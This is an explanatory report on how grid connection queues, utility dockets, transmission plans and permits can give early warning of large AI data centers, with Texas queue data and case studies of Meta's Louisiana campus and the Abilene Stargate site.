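# Grid connection queues and large-load requests as early warning of new AI data centers

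## How a data center gets its electricity, and what records that leaves

A utility may need years to build the lines that supply a large data center, so developers usually request electricity long before the computers arrive. If the amount exceeds a threshold, which varies by region, the utility treats the application as a large-load request and studies how the new customer would affect the grid. The requests waiting for study or construction form a connection queue. In the United States, these queues grew to hundreds of gigawatts during the data-center rush that began around 2023. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW). ERCOT (2026), which runs the Texas grid, estimates that 75 MW supplies 18,750 homes there at peak hours.

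Utilities keep these records to plan the grid, but foreign governments, inspectors and researchers can also use them to learn of a large AI site before it runs. This would be most useful if states or companies one day have to report such sites under an agreement. An undeclared data center is one that someone had a duty to report and did not. Chips are small enough to ship and store out of sight, but a supply of several hundred megawatts normally needs high-voltage lines, transformers and a utility's cooperation, and it stays in one place.

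### Why AI computing shows up as electrical load

Training a large AI model keeps tens of thousands of specialized processors busy at once for weeks or months, and nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, estimates that a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs about 150 MW of "critical IT power", the power used by the computing equipment itself. That is 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per chip, more than twice the 700 watts the chip alone uses, because each server also contains ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies. If cooling and electrical losses add a fifth, a round number assumed here for illustration, the whole site draws 180 MW, or 1.8 kW per chip. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that xAI trained its Grok 4 model on computing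 equal to about 100,000 H100s.

An outsider can reverse this calculation to estimate a site's chips from its power. At 1.8 kW per chip, a 1 GW site can power about 550,000 H100s. Nvidia's later GB200 does roughly twice as much computing per watt, so the same site filled with GB200s would provide about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, the unit analysts use to compare mixed hardware. Someone who knows a site's megawatts but not its chips can easily be wrong about its computing power by a factor of two. For the same reason, any reporting threshold set in megawatts allows more computing to go unreported with each generation of chips.

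AI data centers pack this load much more tightly than older ones. According to Epoch AI, a single rack of 72 Nvidia processors draws over 100 kW, compared with about 10 kW for a rack in an ordinary data center. Developers place the racks close together because the chips have to exchange data quickly, which creates a very large demand at one address. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need about as much electricity as the city of Seattle.

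### Who takes part

The utility sells electricity to customers and usually owns the local wires. In some regions it is vertically integrated, meaning it also owns the power plants and transmission lines. In others, a separate grid operator plans and runs the transmission network for many utilities, as ERCOT does in Texas and PJM in the eastern United States.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves transmission rates and terms, while state and local regulators decide on siting, retail service and how retail customers share the cost, according to *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight.

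The customer side may involve two companies. A developer finds land, applies for power and puts up the buildings, and a tenant rents the space and fills it with computers. Some AI companies do both jobs, but many rent, so the application may be in the name of a property firm with no obvious link to AI.

### From first inquiry to full power

*Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (Thomas and Matevosyan, 2026) reviews current US practice for the Energy Systems Integration Group, an industry research group. It describes a complete connection process as having seven phases: early talks, application, three rounds of study, a signed agreement and construction. Thomas and Matevosyan found the complete process in only a minority of places. Texas has one of the best-documented processes, so it is the main example below.

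**Inquiry.** The developer tells a utility the project's rough size and some possible locations, and the utility explains its requirements and timetable. These exchanges leave emails and meeting notes, which normally stay with the two companies.

The formal application for a grid connection states the demand in megawatts, the location, the technical design and the planned growth, and the customer pays a deposit or fee with it. In Texas, the customer sends it to the local transmission company, which notifies ERCOT, and ERCOT gives the project an identification number. The Texas Tribune reported in June 2026 that a company had only to fill out an information form to get in line. Some customers file several applications for one facility because they cannot tell which utility will be quickest.

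The application is the earliest document that gives a place, a size and a date together, so it is the one an outside observer would most like to have, but few people can read it. Since July 2026, ERCOT's *Large Load Additions at New or Modification of Existing Load Interconnection(s)* (2026), the relevant chapter of the Texas grid rulebook, has expressly classed customer-specific information from utilities as "Protected Information". The public gets a monthly chart instead. ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) explains the chart's five categories: projects with no study submitted, those under ERCOT review, those with approved studies, those with permission to switch on that have not done so, and those that ERCOT has observed drawing power. A new application adds to the total in the first category, but the chart does not name it.

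**System study.** Engineers simulate the grid with the new load to see whether lines overload or voltages become unstable when something else fails. *ESIG Large Load Task Force*, a set of slides by Thomas on the same project, gives a study time of 3 to 12 months for vertically integrated utilities outside the organized markets, 6 to 18 for cooperatives and 6 to 24 for companies working under a grid operator.

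The study reports go to the transmission company, its affected neighbors and ERCOT. They contain information about other projects, since the engineers have to include nearby large loads that have already made firm commitments. ERCOT invites the applicant to the opening meeting but has the applicant's staff leave the room when confidential matters come up. ERCOT changed its method in 2026 because one new gigawatt project could invalidate the finished studies of nearby projects. It now studies eligible projects together, in batches. It plans to tell the first group in spring 2027 how much power each project can have, and to publish a transmission plan that fall.

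At the agreement stage, the developer has to commit money. Under the rules of December 2025, a customer with approved studies had 180 days to sign, post financial security and tell the utility to start building, after which ERCOT could begin to cancel the project. The 2026 rules require more evidence. A developer using one route into the first batch had to swear to the utility that it held the land by deed, lease or purchase contract, had ordered all equipment with a lead time of 18 months or more, and had an end customer signed up for at least five years. If the utility cannot work out a project's share of grid upgrades, the security is $50,000 per MW, or $50 million for a 1 GW site.

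These papers would show an inspector where the site is and who will use it. The utility holds them, and ERCOT may ask for them. Only the deed, which the county enters in its land records, regularly becomes public.

State regulators can require utilities to disclose more. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a review for the US Department of Energy's Berkeley Lab, lists several ongoing reporting requirements: Georgia Power reports quarterly on large loads, Duke Energy reports twice a year in North Carolina on projects at an advanced stage, and Entergy Arkansas reports annually on its service for large, dense loads.

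**Construction.** The utility generally starts work once it has the signed agreements, the financial security and the notice to proceed. It builds or reinforces lines, and either the utility or the customer builds a substation, where transformers lower the transmission voltage for use on the site. New lines must also be included in a transmission plan. In the Midwest, Kahrl and Frick explain, transmission owners report the requested megawatts and the necessary upgrades to the regional grid operator, MISO, for its annual expansion plan. From this stage on, anyone with satellite images can also look for the work.

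**Energization** is when the connection goes live. Before then, the project must be in the computer model that ERCOT's control room uses, and its meters must be sending accurate readings. ERCOT then approves the switch-on, and the project's megawatts move to another band of the public chart.

Few large sites take their full power on the first day. Texas requires a Load Commissioning Plan, a schedule of the steps to the customer's peak demand. The local utility must report a customer that exceeds its demand limit, and the utility needs ERCOT's written approval before raising that limit when a new line comes into service. The plan is in effect a forecast of the site's growth, but normally only the customer, the utilities involved and ERCOT see it.

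Other regions may soon publish more. In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads; ERCOT, which lies largely outside FERC's authority, was not among them. According to Holland & Knight's summary of the replies, PJM proposes a registry of existing large loads, MISO proposes a public dashboard, and New York's operator proposes to publish summaries of grid upgrades. As of December 2026, FERC had not ruled on these proposals. Their usefulness to outsiders will depend on whether the entries name sites.

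### The queue of power plants

Power plants also wait in line to connect to the grid, and for years most people in the industry used "queue" to mean only that line. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) defines "interconnection queues" as the lists of proposed power plants going through impact studies. Gigawatts in those queues are offers to supply electricity, while gigawatts in the consumers' queue are requests to use it.

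Press reports often confuse the queue for new power plants with the queue for large electricity consumers, and the power-plant figures are much easier to find. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2026) counts about 8,200 projects at the end of 2025, including 1,312 GW of generation. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Interconnection Queue Data Through 2024* (2025) is a public, downloadable spreadsheet of individual projects, covering grid operators and utilities with about 97% of installed US capacity. Nobody publishes data on that scale for consumers. The consultancy BCG left US demand out of its comparison of queues across countries because utilities generally manage those requests themselves.

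Grid operators handled connection requests from power plants, and FERC standardized that process from 2003 onward, partly to give new generators fair and transparent access. Individual utilities continued to handle requests from loads, which was adequate while big requests were rare. In 2026, Kahrl and Frick could find only three grid operators with a large-load process of their own: ERCOT, New York's NYISO, and SPP in the central states. Thomas lists "limited transparency of queues" among the problems common to every type of utility.

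Some sources mix requests to use power with requests to supply it. A November 2025 bulletin to New York's reliability council (NYSRC 2025) covers large loads "in the NYISO Interconnection Queue" next to snapshots of the solar, wind and storage projects there. A data center with its own power plant can appear twice, because the utility studies its demand and the grid operator studies its generators. Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM has proposed to study both kinds of request in a single one-year review, so the overlap may grow. Readers need to know whether a queue figure in the news counts megawatts for sale or for use before drawing conclusions about data centers from it.

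### Early, complete, specific

Whether a record helps find an undeclared data center depends on how early the record appears, how many of the sites it covers, and whether it shows that a site is for AI.

*Early* here means early for an outsider, since a utility may know of a project two years before anyone else does. The warning time runs from the day an outsider could first read the record to the day the data center starts operating. Thomas and Matevosyan estimate that developing a data center takes roughly two to three years, which is the time available for a warning. Records that come out quickly tend to be vague. The Texas chart is published every month but includes no names. The transmission plan should show where the grid has to grow, but ERCOT will publish it more than a year after the July 2026 deadline for the projects it covers.

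The record is *complete* if it includes every large site, but some will be missing. ERCOT told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that a facility with no grid connection would generally fall outside its process, though Texas might still require it to register. Sites below the size threshold will also be missing. An easy entry rule captures nearly everyone who wants a connection, but it also fills the list with speculative requests, which have no firm project behind them or duplicate a request elsewhere. Stricter rules reduce the number of speculative requests but delay the point at which a real project stands out from the rest.

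*Specific* is the hardest of the three to satisfy. Grid operators record the type of load, and ERCOT treats a change of type, such as from a data center to a hydrogen plant, as a material change that may need a new study. But "data center" also covers cloud storage and ordinary business computing. The best technical hint is in the engineering files, because AI training can make a site's demand swing up and down in a way the grid has to withstand. Thomas names such a "highly cyclic load profile" as a reason for a more detailed simulation. But those files are confidential, and a developer that has not yet found a tenant may not know what the computers will do. Epoch AI notes that even after a data center is built, outsiders often cannot say for sure who is using its computing.

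## What queue totals showed, and how much of the queue gets built

Because utilities keep most individual applications confidential, outsiders have had to rely on totals. A queue total adds up the megawatts that customers have requested. A load forecast is a utility's or grid operator's estimate of future demand, and it normally counts only some of those requests. For example, American Electric Power (AEP), which owns utilities in several states, had 190 GW in its raw queue in 2025, about five times the size of its existing system. S&P Global (2025) reported that AEP's customers had committed to only 24 GW by 2030, including 18 GW from data centers. AEP bases its forecast on these commitments.

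### What the forecasts showed in 2023

US utilities and grid operators send FERC a demand forecast each year, and the consultancy Grid Strategies adds them up. *The Era of Flat Power Demand is Over* (Wilson and Zimmerman, 2023) compared the 2022 and 2023 filings and found that expected growth over the next five years had risen from 2.6% to 4.7%. Planners expected peak demand to grow by 38 GW by 2028, after a decade of predicting growth of about 0.5% a year. Ten planning areas accounted for all of the increase, and the combined forecast for the rest of the country fell slightly.

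Regional documents showed the change months before the national report in December. In the first half of 2023, PJM described "unprecedented data center load growth", most of it in Loudoun County, Virginia, and noted that one site in Frederick, Maryland, could add 800 MW. Dominion, the utility that serves much of Loudoun County, wrote in its May 2023 plan that since 2019 it had connected 75 data centers that would eventually need 3 GW in total.

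These documents were less useful for identifying the cause of the growth. Dominion put the move to cloud computing first among its reasons for growth and AI last. ERCOT forecast 7.4 GW of new large loads in Texas and expected about half to come from industry and half from "large flexible loads", commonly cryptocurrency miners. A careful reader in mid-2023 could have learned that data centers were straining the grid in northern Virginia, but would have had little reason to suspect that AI was a major cause.

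The Virginia records ran perhaps half a year ahead of general awareness of AI's effect on electricity demand, while the national total came out at about the same time as that awareness. Latitude Media's *One US load growth estimate quadrupled in just two years* says the Grid Strategies report alarmed the energy sector a year after ChatGPT's November 2022 release, when AI's effect on demand was only starting to become clear. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*, also dates the rapid expansion in PJM's region to about late 2023.

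The early forecasts were also too low. Wilson and Zimmerman noticed that MISO and California's grid operator had included little data-center growth, which they thought could leave 3 to 5 GW out of the national figure. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, kept its forecast details confidential, but its chief executive told the board in November 2023 to expect at least 2 GW more than the utility had filed with FERC earlier that year.

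The forecasts then rose quickly. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) lists expected five-year growth of 24 GW in the 2022 filings, 38 GW in 2023, 64 GW in 2024 and 166 GW in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *US Electricity Demand Forecast to Surge 16% Over Next Five Years* (2024) reported a much higher 2024 figure, up to 128 GW, because Grid Strategies had included revisions that grid operators made during the year.

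By 2025 the forecasts were probably too high. Data centers accounted for about 90 GW of the 166 GW, but Wilson and colleagues found that market analysts expected no more than about 65 GW, including in one estimate based on chip shipments. Wilson and colleagues concluded that utilities had overstated either the amount of data-center growth or its speed. Rhodium Group, a research firm, likewise finds that estimates based on connection requests are too high compared with those based on hardware shipments. In January 2026 PJM cut its forecast. Its executives had been warning that requests forwarded by utilities had inflated the numbers to irrational levels, according to Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*. PJM still expected demand to grow by 17% by 2030, mostly because of data centers.

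### The Texas queue

ERCOT has published totals for its large-load queue since October 2022, but only in slide decks. lli-radar's *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live*, an unofficial dataset, collects 30 of these decks, and its first total is 38.1 GW. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* covers 2025, and New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* covers the spring of 2026. The other figures below come from two presentations that ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, gave to a Texas Senate committee in April and July 2026, both titled *ERCOT Update*.

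| Date | Requests in the queue | Data-center share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 38 GW | | lli-radar |
| End of 2024 | 63 GW | | Latitude Media |
| November 2025 | 226 GW | about 77% | Latitude Media |
| March 2026 | 410 GW | about 87% | Vegas |
| Late May 2026 | 438 GW | | New Project Media |
| June 2026 | 474 GW | about 90% | Vegas |

The curve makes the growth look smoother than it was. According to lli-radar, the total jumped by 172 GW in March 2026, mostly because ERCOT entered a group of 137 new applications for about 140 GW. The timing of such a jump depends partly on when ERCOT's staff process the applications. The new applications also covered load planned as far ahead as 2036, whereas ERCOT's chart from the previous summer stopped at 2030.

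Far less load had reached the end of the process. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 9,042 MW had permission to switch on, of which ERCOT had observed 3,883 MW running. (The slide dates these readings March 2025, apparently a misprint.) The second figure is the sum of each site's highest demand that month, so a campus that has opened one of its five halls counts only for what that hall draws.

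### Why the running share is not a completion rate

Dividing 3.9 GW by 410 GW gives slightly under 1%, which lli-radar presents as a "0.9% funnel from request to reality". About a third of the 410 GW had arrived that same month, and data centers take years to build, so the figure does not mean that 99% of requests fail. However, cancelled requests leave the queue, so the total omits many that have already failed, and the percentage is higher than it would be if they were counted.

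A proper completion rate tracks every request customers filed in a given year, including those they later withdrew. The figures below are for an invented utility at the end of 2026.

| Year filed | Requested | Running | Withdrawn | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10 GW | 3 GW | 6 GW | 1 GW |
| 2023 | 20 GW | 3 GW | 12 GW | 5 GW |
| 2024 | 60 GW | 2 GW | 18 GW | 40 GW |
| 2025 | 160 GW | 0 GW | 20 GW | 140 GW |

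This utility would report a queue of 194 GW, with 8 GW running and 186 GW undecided. Dividing the running capacity by the total, as with the Texas figures, gives 4%. But customers have already completed 30% of what they requested in 2022, and that rate will reach 40% if the last undecided gigawatt is built. The rate for 2023 will end up between 15% and 40%. The rate for 2025 could be anything up to 88%, so we can conclude almost nothing about that year yet. To see whether projects are becoming more or less likely to succeed, an analyst should compare each year's requests at the same age, for example by the share running three years after filing.

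Even an accurate completion rate for old requests may not apply to new ones. Vegas marked three periods on a slide of Texas requests by quarter of filing: an initial wave, a quiet period and then a rush of AI data centers seeking firm service, meaning power that normally may not be interrupted. Bitcoin miners who applied in 2022 and AI developers who applied in 2026 differ in size, financing and the kind of service they need.

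ERCOT could do this calculation because it gives each project an identification number. Its public slides show requests by filing date and by current status on separate charts, so outsiders cannot match the two for each project.

A rough substitute is to compare the load planned in the queue with the load later connected. White & Case's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue* (2025) reproduces ERCOT's chart of June 2, 2025, in which customers planned to reach about 18 GW in 2025, 37 GW in 2026 and 156 GW by 2030. In December 2025, according to ERCOT (2025), 7.5 GW had permission to switch on and 3.8 GW was running, or about 41% and 21% of the amount planned for the year. Some of the missing load will come late, so these percentages reflect delays as well as projects that are never built. Either way, the dates in a queue are unreliable even six months ahead.

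Permission to switch on is also a weak guide to how much load will start running in the next few months. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the load approved to switch on rose by about 1.5 GW, while the load actually running rose by less than 0.1 GW.

### What deposits and screening did

Utilities and regulators have begun to demand money and evidence to deter speculative requests, and Texas ran the largest test of this approach in 2026. A customer needed an existing study, a computer model of the site's electrical behavior and the required financial security to enter Batch Zero, the first group of projects that ERCOT studies together.

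In July Vegas reported that 315 projects (274 GW) had no qualifying study and another 47 (20 GW) had not submitted the model. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT in September put 204 projects (66.4 GW) in the top tier and 158 (127.9 GW) in a second tier, and excluded 373 (302.2 GW). The screening removed about three-fifths of the megawatts. The remaining 194 GW was still more than twice the Texas grid's record demand of a little over 90 GW, so much of it is unlikely to be built on the schedule customers requested.

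The excluded projects were not all speculative. Jeff Billo, ERCOT's vice president for interconnection, told its board that some requests without studies might be speculative but others were stuck in transmission companies' backlogs, New Project Media reported. For many of these requests, ERCOT had little more than a size, a date and a rough location.

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit that should test whether customers in Batch Zero told the truth. ERCOT paused both the group study and permission for large data centers to switch on. ERCOT can demand the documents behind each customer's sworn statement, according to Vegas's July slides. It will remove a project if the statement was materially false or the customer does not reply in time, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*. The results, which ERCOT plans to file by December 10, should give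 the first direct measure of how many well-advanced projects have evidence to support their claims. Meanwhile, the pause has distorted the public series, because a finished data center could be waiting for permission to switch on.

Screening can also change a forecast without changing what anyone builds. In April 2026 ERCOT published a preliminary forecast that peak demand would reach 367.8 GW in 2032, more than four times the 2023 record of 85.5 GW, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*. Large loads made up over 250 GW of the forecast. Under a state rule that took effect in March 2026, ERCOT will count only customers with a signed connection agreement in forecasts after 2026. If the Texas forecast drops sharply after that, the new rule may be the whole reason.

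### Expected megawatts

A planner who cannot tell which projects are real can still estimate the expected load by counting each project once, multiplying its size by its chance of completion, and adding the results. The sizes and chances in this example are invented.

| Project | Requests | Chance of completion | Expected load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion of a working data center | 1 × 200 MW | 90% | 180 MW |
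| New site with land, equipment and a tenant | 1 × 300 MW | 80% | 240 MW |
| New site with a tenant but no final location | 3 × 500 MW | 60% | 300 MW |
| Land with no tenant | 1 × 1,000 MW | 20% | 200 MW |

The queue total is 3,000 MW, and the expected load is 920 MW, or 31% of it. The third row matters most because the developer has asked three utilities for the same 500 MW and will build one site at most, so the row's expected load is 60% of 500 MW, or 300 MW. An analyst who counted the three requests as separate projects would expect 900 MW from that row and 1,520 MW overall. Each utility sees only its own request and may not know about the other two.

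The estimate of 920 MW is also uncertain. The site without a tenant will add either 1,000 MW or nothing. If the four projects succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation of the total is about 490 MW. In practice they depend on the same market, so a fall in AI spending could stop several of them at once, and adding more projects to the list would not remove that risk.

For someone looking for a hidden data center, each project's chance of being built is more useful than the region's expected load. An inspector would want to start with the two strongest requests in the table, which make up a sixth of the queue, but a published total does not separate them from the rest.

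### What a total can signal

A queue total shows a trend well. The Texas slides from 2022 to 2026 made it clear that something unusual was happening, even if most of the projects were doubtful. A queue total can also point to a region. ERCOT divides its queue by zone and by transmission company, and the 2023 forecasts singled out northern Virginia.

Queue totals are less informative about AI. Wilson and colleagues found no publicly available utility forecast that tracked AI load separately. Estimates of the data center share also differ. Wang (2025), in *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*, gives 72.9% for the November 2025 queue, while Latitude Media reported 77%. Project size is a better clue. The 137 applications that ERCOT received in early 2026 averaged about 1 GW each, while Wilson and colleagues put the average working US data center at 30 to 60 MW. Ordinary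 business computing does not easily explain that difference. Project counts also need caution, since HPPR's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026) reported more than 1,800 projects in the queue, while ERCOT's September sorting covered 735 projects with a similar number of megawatts.

A queue total is not enough to identify a site or its owner. A 500 MW data center makes up about 0.1% of a 474 GW queue, far less than the total normally changes in a month. ERCOT also merges any category with fewer than five customers into "Other" to protect customer data, which removes the entries most likely to reveal a single project. But in a small utility's territory, one request can change the total noticeably. Wilson and colleagues mention that some smaller utilities expect data centers to make up most of their future demand.

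The grid operator itself knows much more. In 2026, as part of Abbott's audit, ERCOT surveyed 461 data-center projects of 25 MW or more about their power, water and ownership, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). ERCOT first promised to keep individual answers confidential, then asked the developers for permission to publish their energy and water use, noise levels and coordinates. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that the developers of six projects had indicated by December 3 that they were open to this. ERCOT has since offered to publish only the county, and it will not list projects that refuse. Such a voluntary register would be almost useless for finding a site whose owner wanted to keep it quiet.

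### The federal orders of 2026 and PJM's registry

FERC's orders of June 18, 2026, to the six regional grid operators raised five issues: how customers apply and how engineers study their requests, who pays for upgrades, how to treat customers with power plants on or next to their sites, flexible service for customers that can reduce demand, and joint studies of loads and nearby generators. None of these is mainly about public information. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would impose its own solutions if the operators did not fix the problems (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

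The operators' November replies would nevertheless create new records. PJM's is the most relevant to finding data centers. It proposes a Large Load Registry of customers with 50 MW or more at a single location, according to The Vanguard USA, a small news outlet. The registry would record each customer's current service as a baseline, and PJM would have to study any new or increased request for transmission service. That would cover sites already connected to the grid, which a queue of new applications leaves out, and make it harder for them to expand without leaving a record. A factory converted into a data center might still go unnoticed if its demand stayed at the baseline.

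PJM also wants to set a 50 MW limit, with some exemptions, on how much on-site power a retail customer can subtract from its grid usage, Holland & Knight notes. Today a large on-site generator can make a data center look smaller in the grid's accounts.

It is less clear who could read the registry. Published accounts of the filing describe what PJM would enter but mention no public access. PJM says the wider reform is meant to show states and utilities which transmission costs come from data centers, so that they can bill the companies responsible. States and utilities are therefore the most likely readers of any detailed information. Even a closed registry would help a future inspector, because a government could order PJM to open an existing list much more quickly than it could collect the same information from dozens of utilities.

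SPP, the grid operator for the central states, proposes to make its transmission expansion plan searchable, which would help outsiders more directly than a confidential list. California's operator would leave local utilities in the lead, so its records would probably stay scattered among them. PJM has asked FERC to rule within 120 days of its November 16 filing and to let the first changes take effect on March 16, 2027.

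## Utility dockets, transmission plans and permits that revealed single sites

Queue totals leave out names and addresses, but a large project also produces documents that include them. A utility that wants to build power plants for a new customer applies to its state regulator, which opens a case file called a docket. The developer applies to an environmental agency for a permit to run generators and often negotiates a tax reduction with a county. Officials need site details to decide these requests, and they usually publish at least part of each file.

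### What each record contains

| Record | Typical contents | When it appears | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docket for power plants or lines | Plant size, county, start dates; sometimes the customer | Before the utility builds | State regulator's bulletin and website |
| Transmission plan | Names and voltages of lines and substations; sometimes new load in MW | After the utility has chosen the upgrades | Grid operator's planning papers |
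| Air permit | Number and size of generators, coordinates, applicant | Before the generators run, but sometimes after construction starts | State environmental agency |
| Water and building permits | Address, buildings, cooling equipment | Shortly before or during construction | Local permit databases |
| Tax agreement | Investment, jobs, acreage, developer | While the developer is still negotiating | County or public finance authority |

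A docket usually has the most detail. The utility has to explain how much power its proposed plants would produce, where they would be built and why customers need them, and opponents can question its witnesses. Dockets for power plants exist mainly where utilities own the plants. In most of Texas separate companies build them, so the state regulator receives no comparable application.

Transmission plans are less specific. MISO, whose region runs from the Midwest down to Louisiana, lets utilities ask for a faster review of urgent projects. MISO's *Expedited Project Review Results and Recommendation* (December 2025) covered eleven such projects, which together would serve 2,350 MW of new load at single points and fix some other reliability problems. The entry for one, West Glencoe, has a project number, the name of the local utility and the label "Load Growth". A reader can find the town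 from that but would have to look elsewhere to learn whether the load is a data center or a factory.

Data centers normally need an air permit because their backup generators burn diesel. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the permit shows at least the number of generators and the size of each. Operators often install enough backup to carry the whole site at its peak, so adding up the generators' capacities gives a rough estimate of demand. The method is becoming less reliable because the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than they would need to run at full power.

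Air permits can also give late warning. Misae Gas Power applied on December 23, 2025, to install 206 gas generators, totaling 519 MW, at a data center outside San Antonio. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) granted the permit 22 days later, according to Route Fifty's *In the West Texas oil patch, companies plan gas power plants* (2026).

Local permits are useful for checking other evidence. A permit document for one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, listed a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW of cooling. Epoch AI had estimated 210.5 MW from an aerial photograph.

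Tax agreements sometimes describe the power supply as well. Amended filings in Armstrong County, Texas, showed that the developer Crusoe had added gas turbines and batteries to its Goodnight data center, according to New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix*. The amended filings left out other details, so a searcher should save each version.

### Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana

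Meta negotiated in Louisiana for about ten months before its planned site became public. *The behind-the-scenes story of how Meta's $10 billion data center came to Louisiana* (Riegel, 2025) reconstructs the talks from interviews with 12 participants. Meta executives visited Entergy Louisiana, a vertically integrated utility, in January 2024 and met Governor Jeff Landry in early February. State officials signed non-disclosure agreements.

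That spring, legislators rewrote a bill on rural broadband to give tax rebates to data centers instead. Landry signed it on June 19. A close reader of the bill could have guessed that the state was trying to attract a large data center, but would not have learned where it would go.

The site's location became public through plans for its electricity supply. On October 30, 2024, Entergy Louisiana asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission to approve three gas-fired power plants, a 500-kilovolt transmission line and new substations in connection with service to one customer. The commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review* gives the plants' combined capacity as 2,262 MW.

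Investors could read the application about a week before it appeared in the commission's official bulletin on November 8. In Entergy's *ETR Q3 2024 Earnings Call* (2024), held the day after the filing, chief executive Drew Marsh said the company had posted the public version on its investor website. He declined to identify the customer but said it was the main reason Entergy now expected industrial sales to grow by 11% to 12% a year through 2028, three percentage points more than before.

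The public version placed one of the gas plants next to the customer's data center in Richland Parish (a parish is Louisiana's equivalent of a county), as Axios' *Meta planning big data center in Louisiana* (2024) reported. Later public testimony gave the schedule. *Direct Testimony of Devi Glick* (2025) cites Entergy's witness for the data center's plan to take construction power in 2025 and reach full load by 2029. Kunkel's *Direct Testimony* (2025) gives start dates of December 2028 for the two plants next to the site and December 2029 for the third, elsewhere in the state.

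The customer's demand was confidential and is blanked out in the public copy of Kunkel's testimony, but the size of the power plants gave a rough idea of it. At 1.8 kW per chip, the plants' 2,262 MW could run about 1.3 million H100s, or about 2.5 million H100-equivalents if Meta used GB200s. The estimate is rough because the utility also planned to buy power from elsewhere and needs some capacity in reserve. In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the finished campus would have the equivalent of 5 million H100s, twice the GB200 figure. By then Meta had asked for more power, and newer chips do more computing per watt.

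MISO later published an approximate value for the figure hidden in the regulator's file. Entergy had asked for a fast review in MISO's queue of power plants, where applicants must identify the load or shortage a new plant would address. S&P Global found that MISO listed the need in Richland Parish as more than 2.00 to 2.25 GW, caused by a "hyperscale" (very large) data center.

The customer's identity came from other sources. State filings described a "Project Sucre" on 2,250 acres of farmland and named a company called Laidley LLC. A preliminary agreement between Laidley and the Northwest Louisiana Finance Authority put the investment at between $5 billion and more than $10 billion. Richland Parish is in the northeast of the state, but the state's lawyer used the northwestern authority because the parish's own industrial development board was defunct, Riegel explains. Someone who searched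 only the parish's records would have missed the agreement.

On November 19 Axios connected these filings with Entergy's application and reported, citing a person with direct knowledge, that Laidley belonged to Meta. Meta declined to comment. Foster Campbell, a state public service commissioner, also confirmed Meta's role, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta plans $5bn data center campus in Louisiana* (2024). Meta announced the project on December 4 in Louisiana Economic Development's press release *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana* and said site work would begin that month. Entergy had filed its application 35 days earlier.

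More information came out in the docket after the announcement. Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) counts more than 1,400 requests for information from the other parties. Its public version lists the substations, including Smalling (beside an existing 500 kV line), Car Gas Road and six on the customer's side. The company's public fact sheet, *NELA Transmission Lines 500kV*, describes two new lines of about 25 miles each.

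The case file contains very little about the computers. Two advocacy groups wanted Meta and Laidley to join the case because Entergy could not supply studies showing why the customer needed a particular amount of power. Entergy replied that the commission's role was to approve the utility's power plants and lines, and that it had no say over the data center. In April 2025 the judge sided with Entergy. Glick, who testified for the Sierra Club, found that neither company had described how the site's demand would vary from hour to hour, information that could have helped distinguish AI training from ordinary computing. The commission approved the plants in August 2025.

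Meta's later expansion of the project came with much less warning. Entergy Louisiana's *Filing Notice* (2026) announced an application, filed on March 25, 2026, to serve an unnamed "new customer" in northeast Louisiana. Meta and Entergy announced the expansion two days later, according to Rapides Parish Journal's *Louisiana's data center boom reaches new heights* (2026). The application covers seven more gas plants with a combined 5,200 MW for a second campus next to the first, according to Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Meta Demands More Energy & Entergy Plans for More Gas-Fired Power* (2026). Companies that are ready to announce a project can time the filing to suit the announcement, so the 35 days of warning in the first case may have been unusually long.

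### The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas

Construction in Abilene started before the main public application for on-site power was filed. Crusoe is building the campus, Oracle leases it and runs the computers, and OpenAI is the best-known user. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-center projects, dates the first land clearing to June 2024. Omaira Garcia, who owns a small ranch next door, learned of OpenAI's plans only after construction began that summer, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build AI power plants*.

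ERCOT's public queue figures do not name sites, so air permits are the most specific public documents. Cleanview reports that Crusoe applied to TCEQ in January 2025 to generate power at the site, seven months after clearing started. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* lists Crusoe as the applicant, gives the site's name as "Longhorn Data Center" and includes coordinates precise enough to find it on a satellite image.

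Another TCEQ summary lists a different applicant, the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association, which wanted permission to burn diesel for up to 200 hours a year in five gas turbines that an earlier permit already covered. The turbines are 34.1 MW each, or about 170 MW in total.

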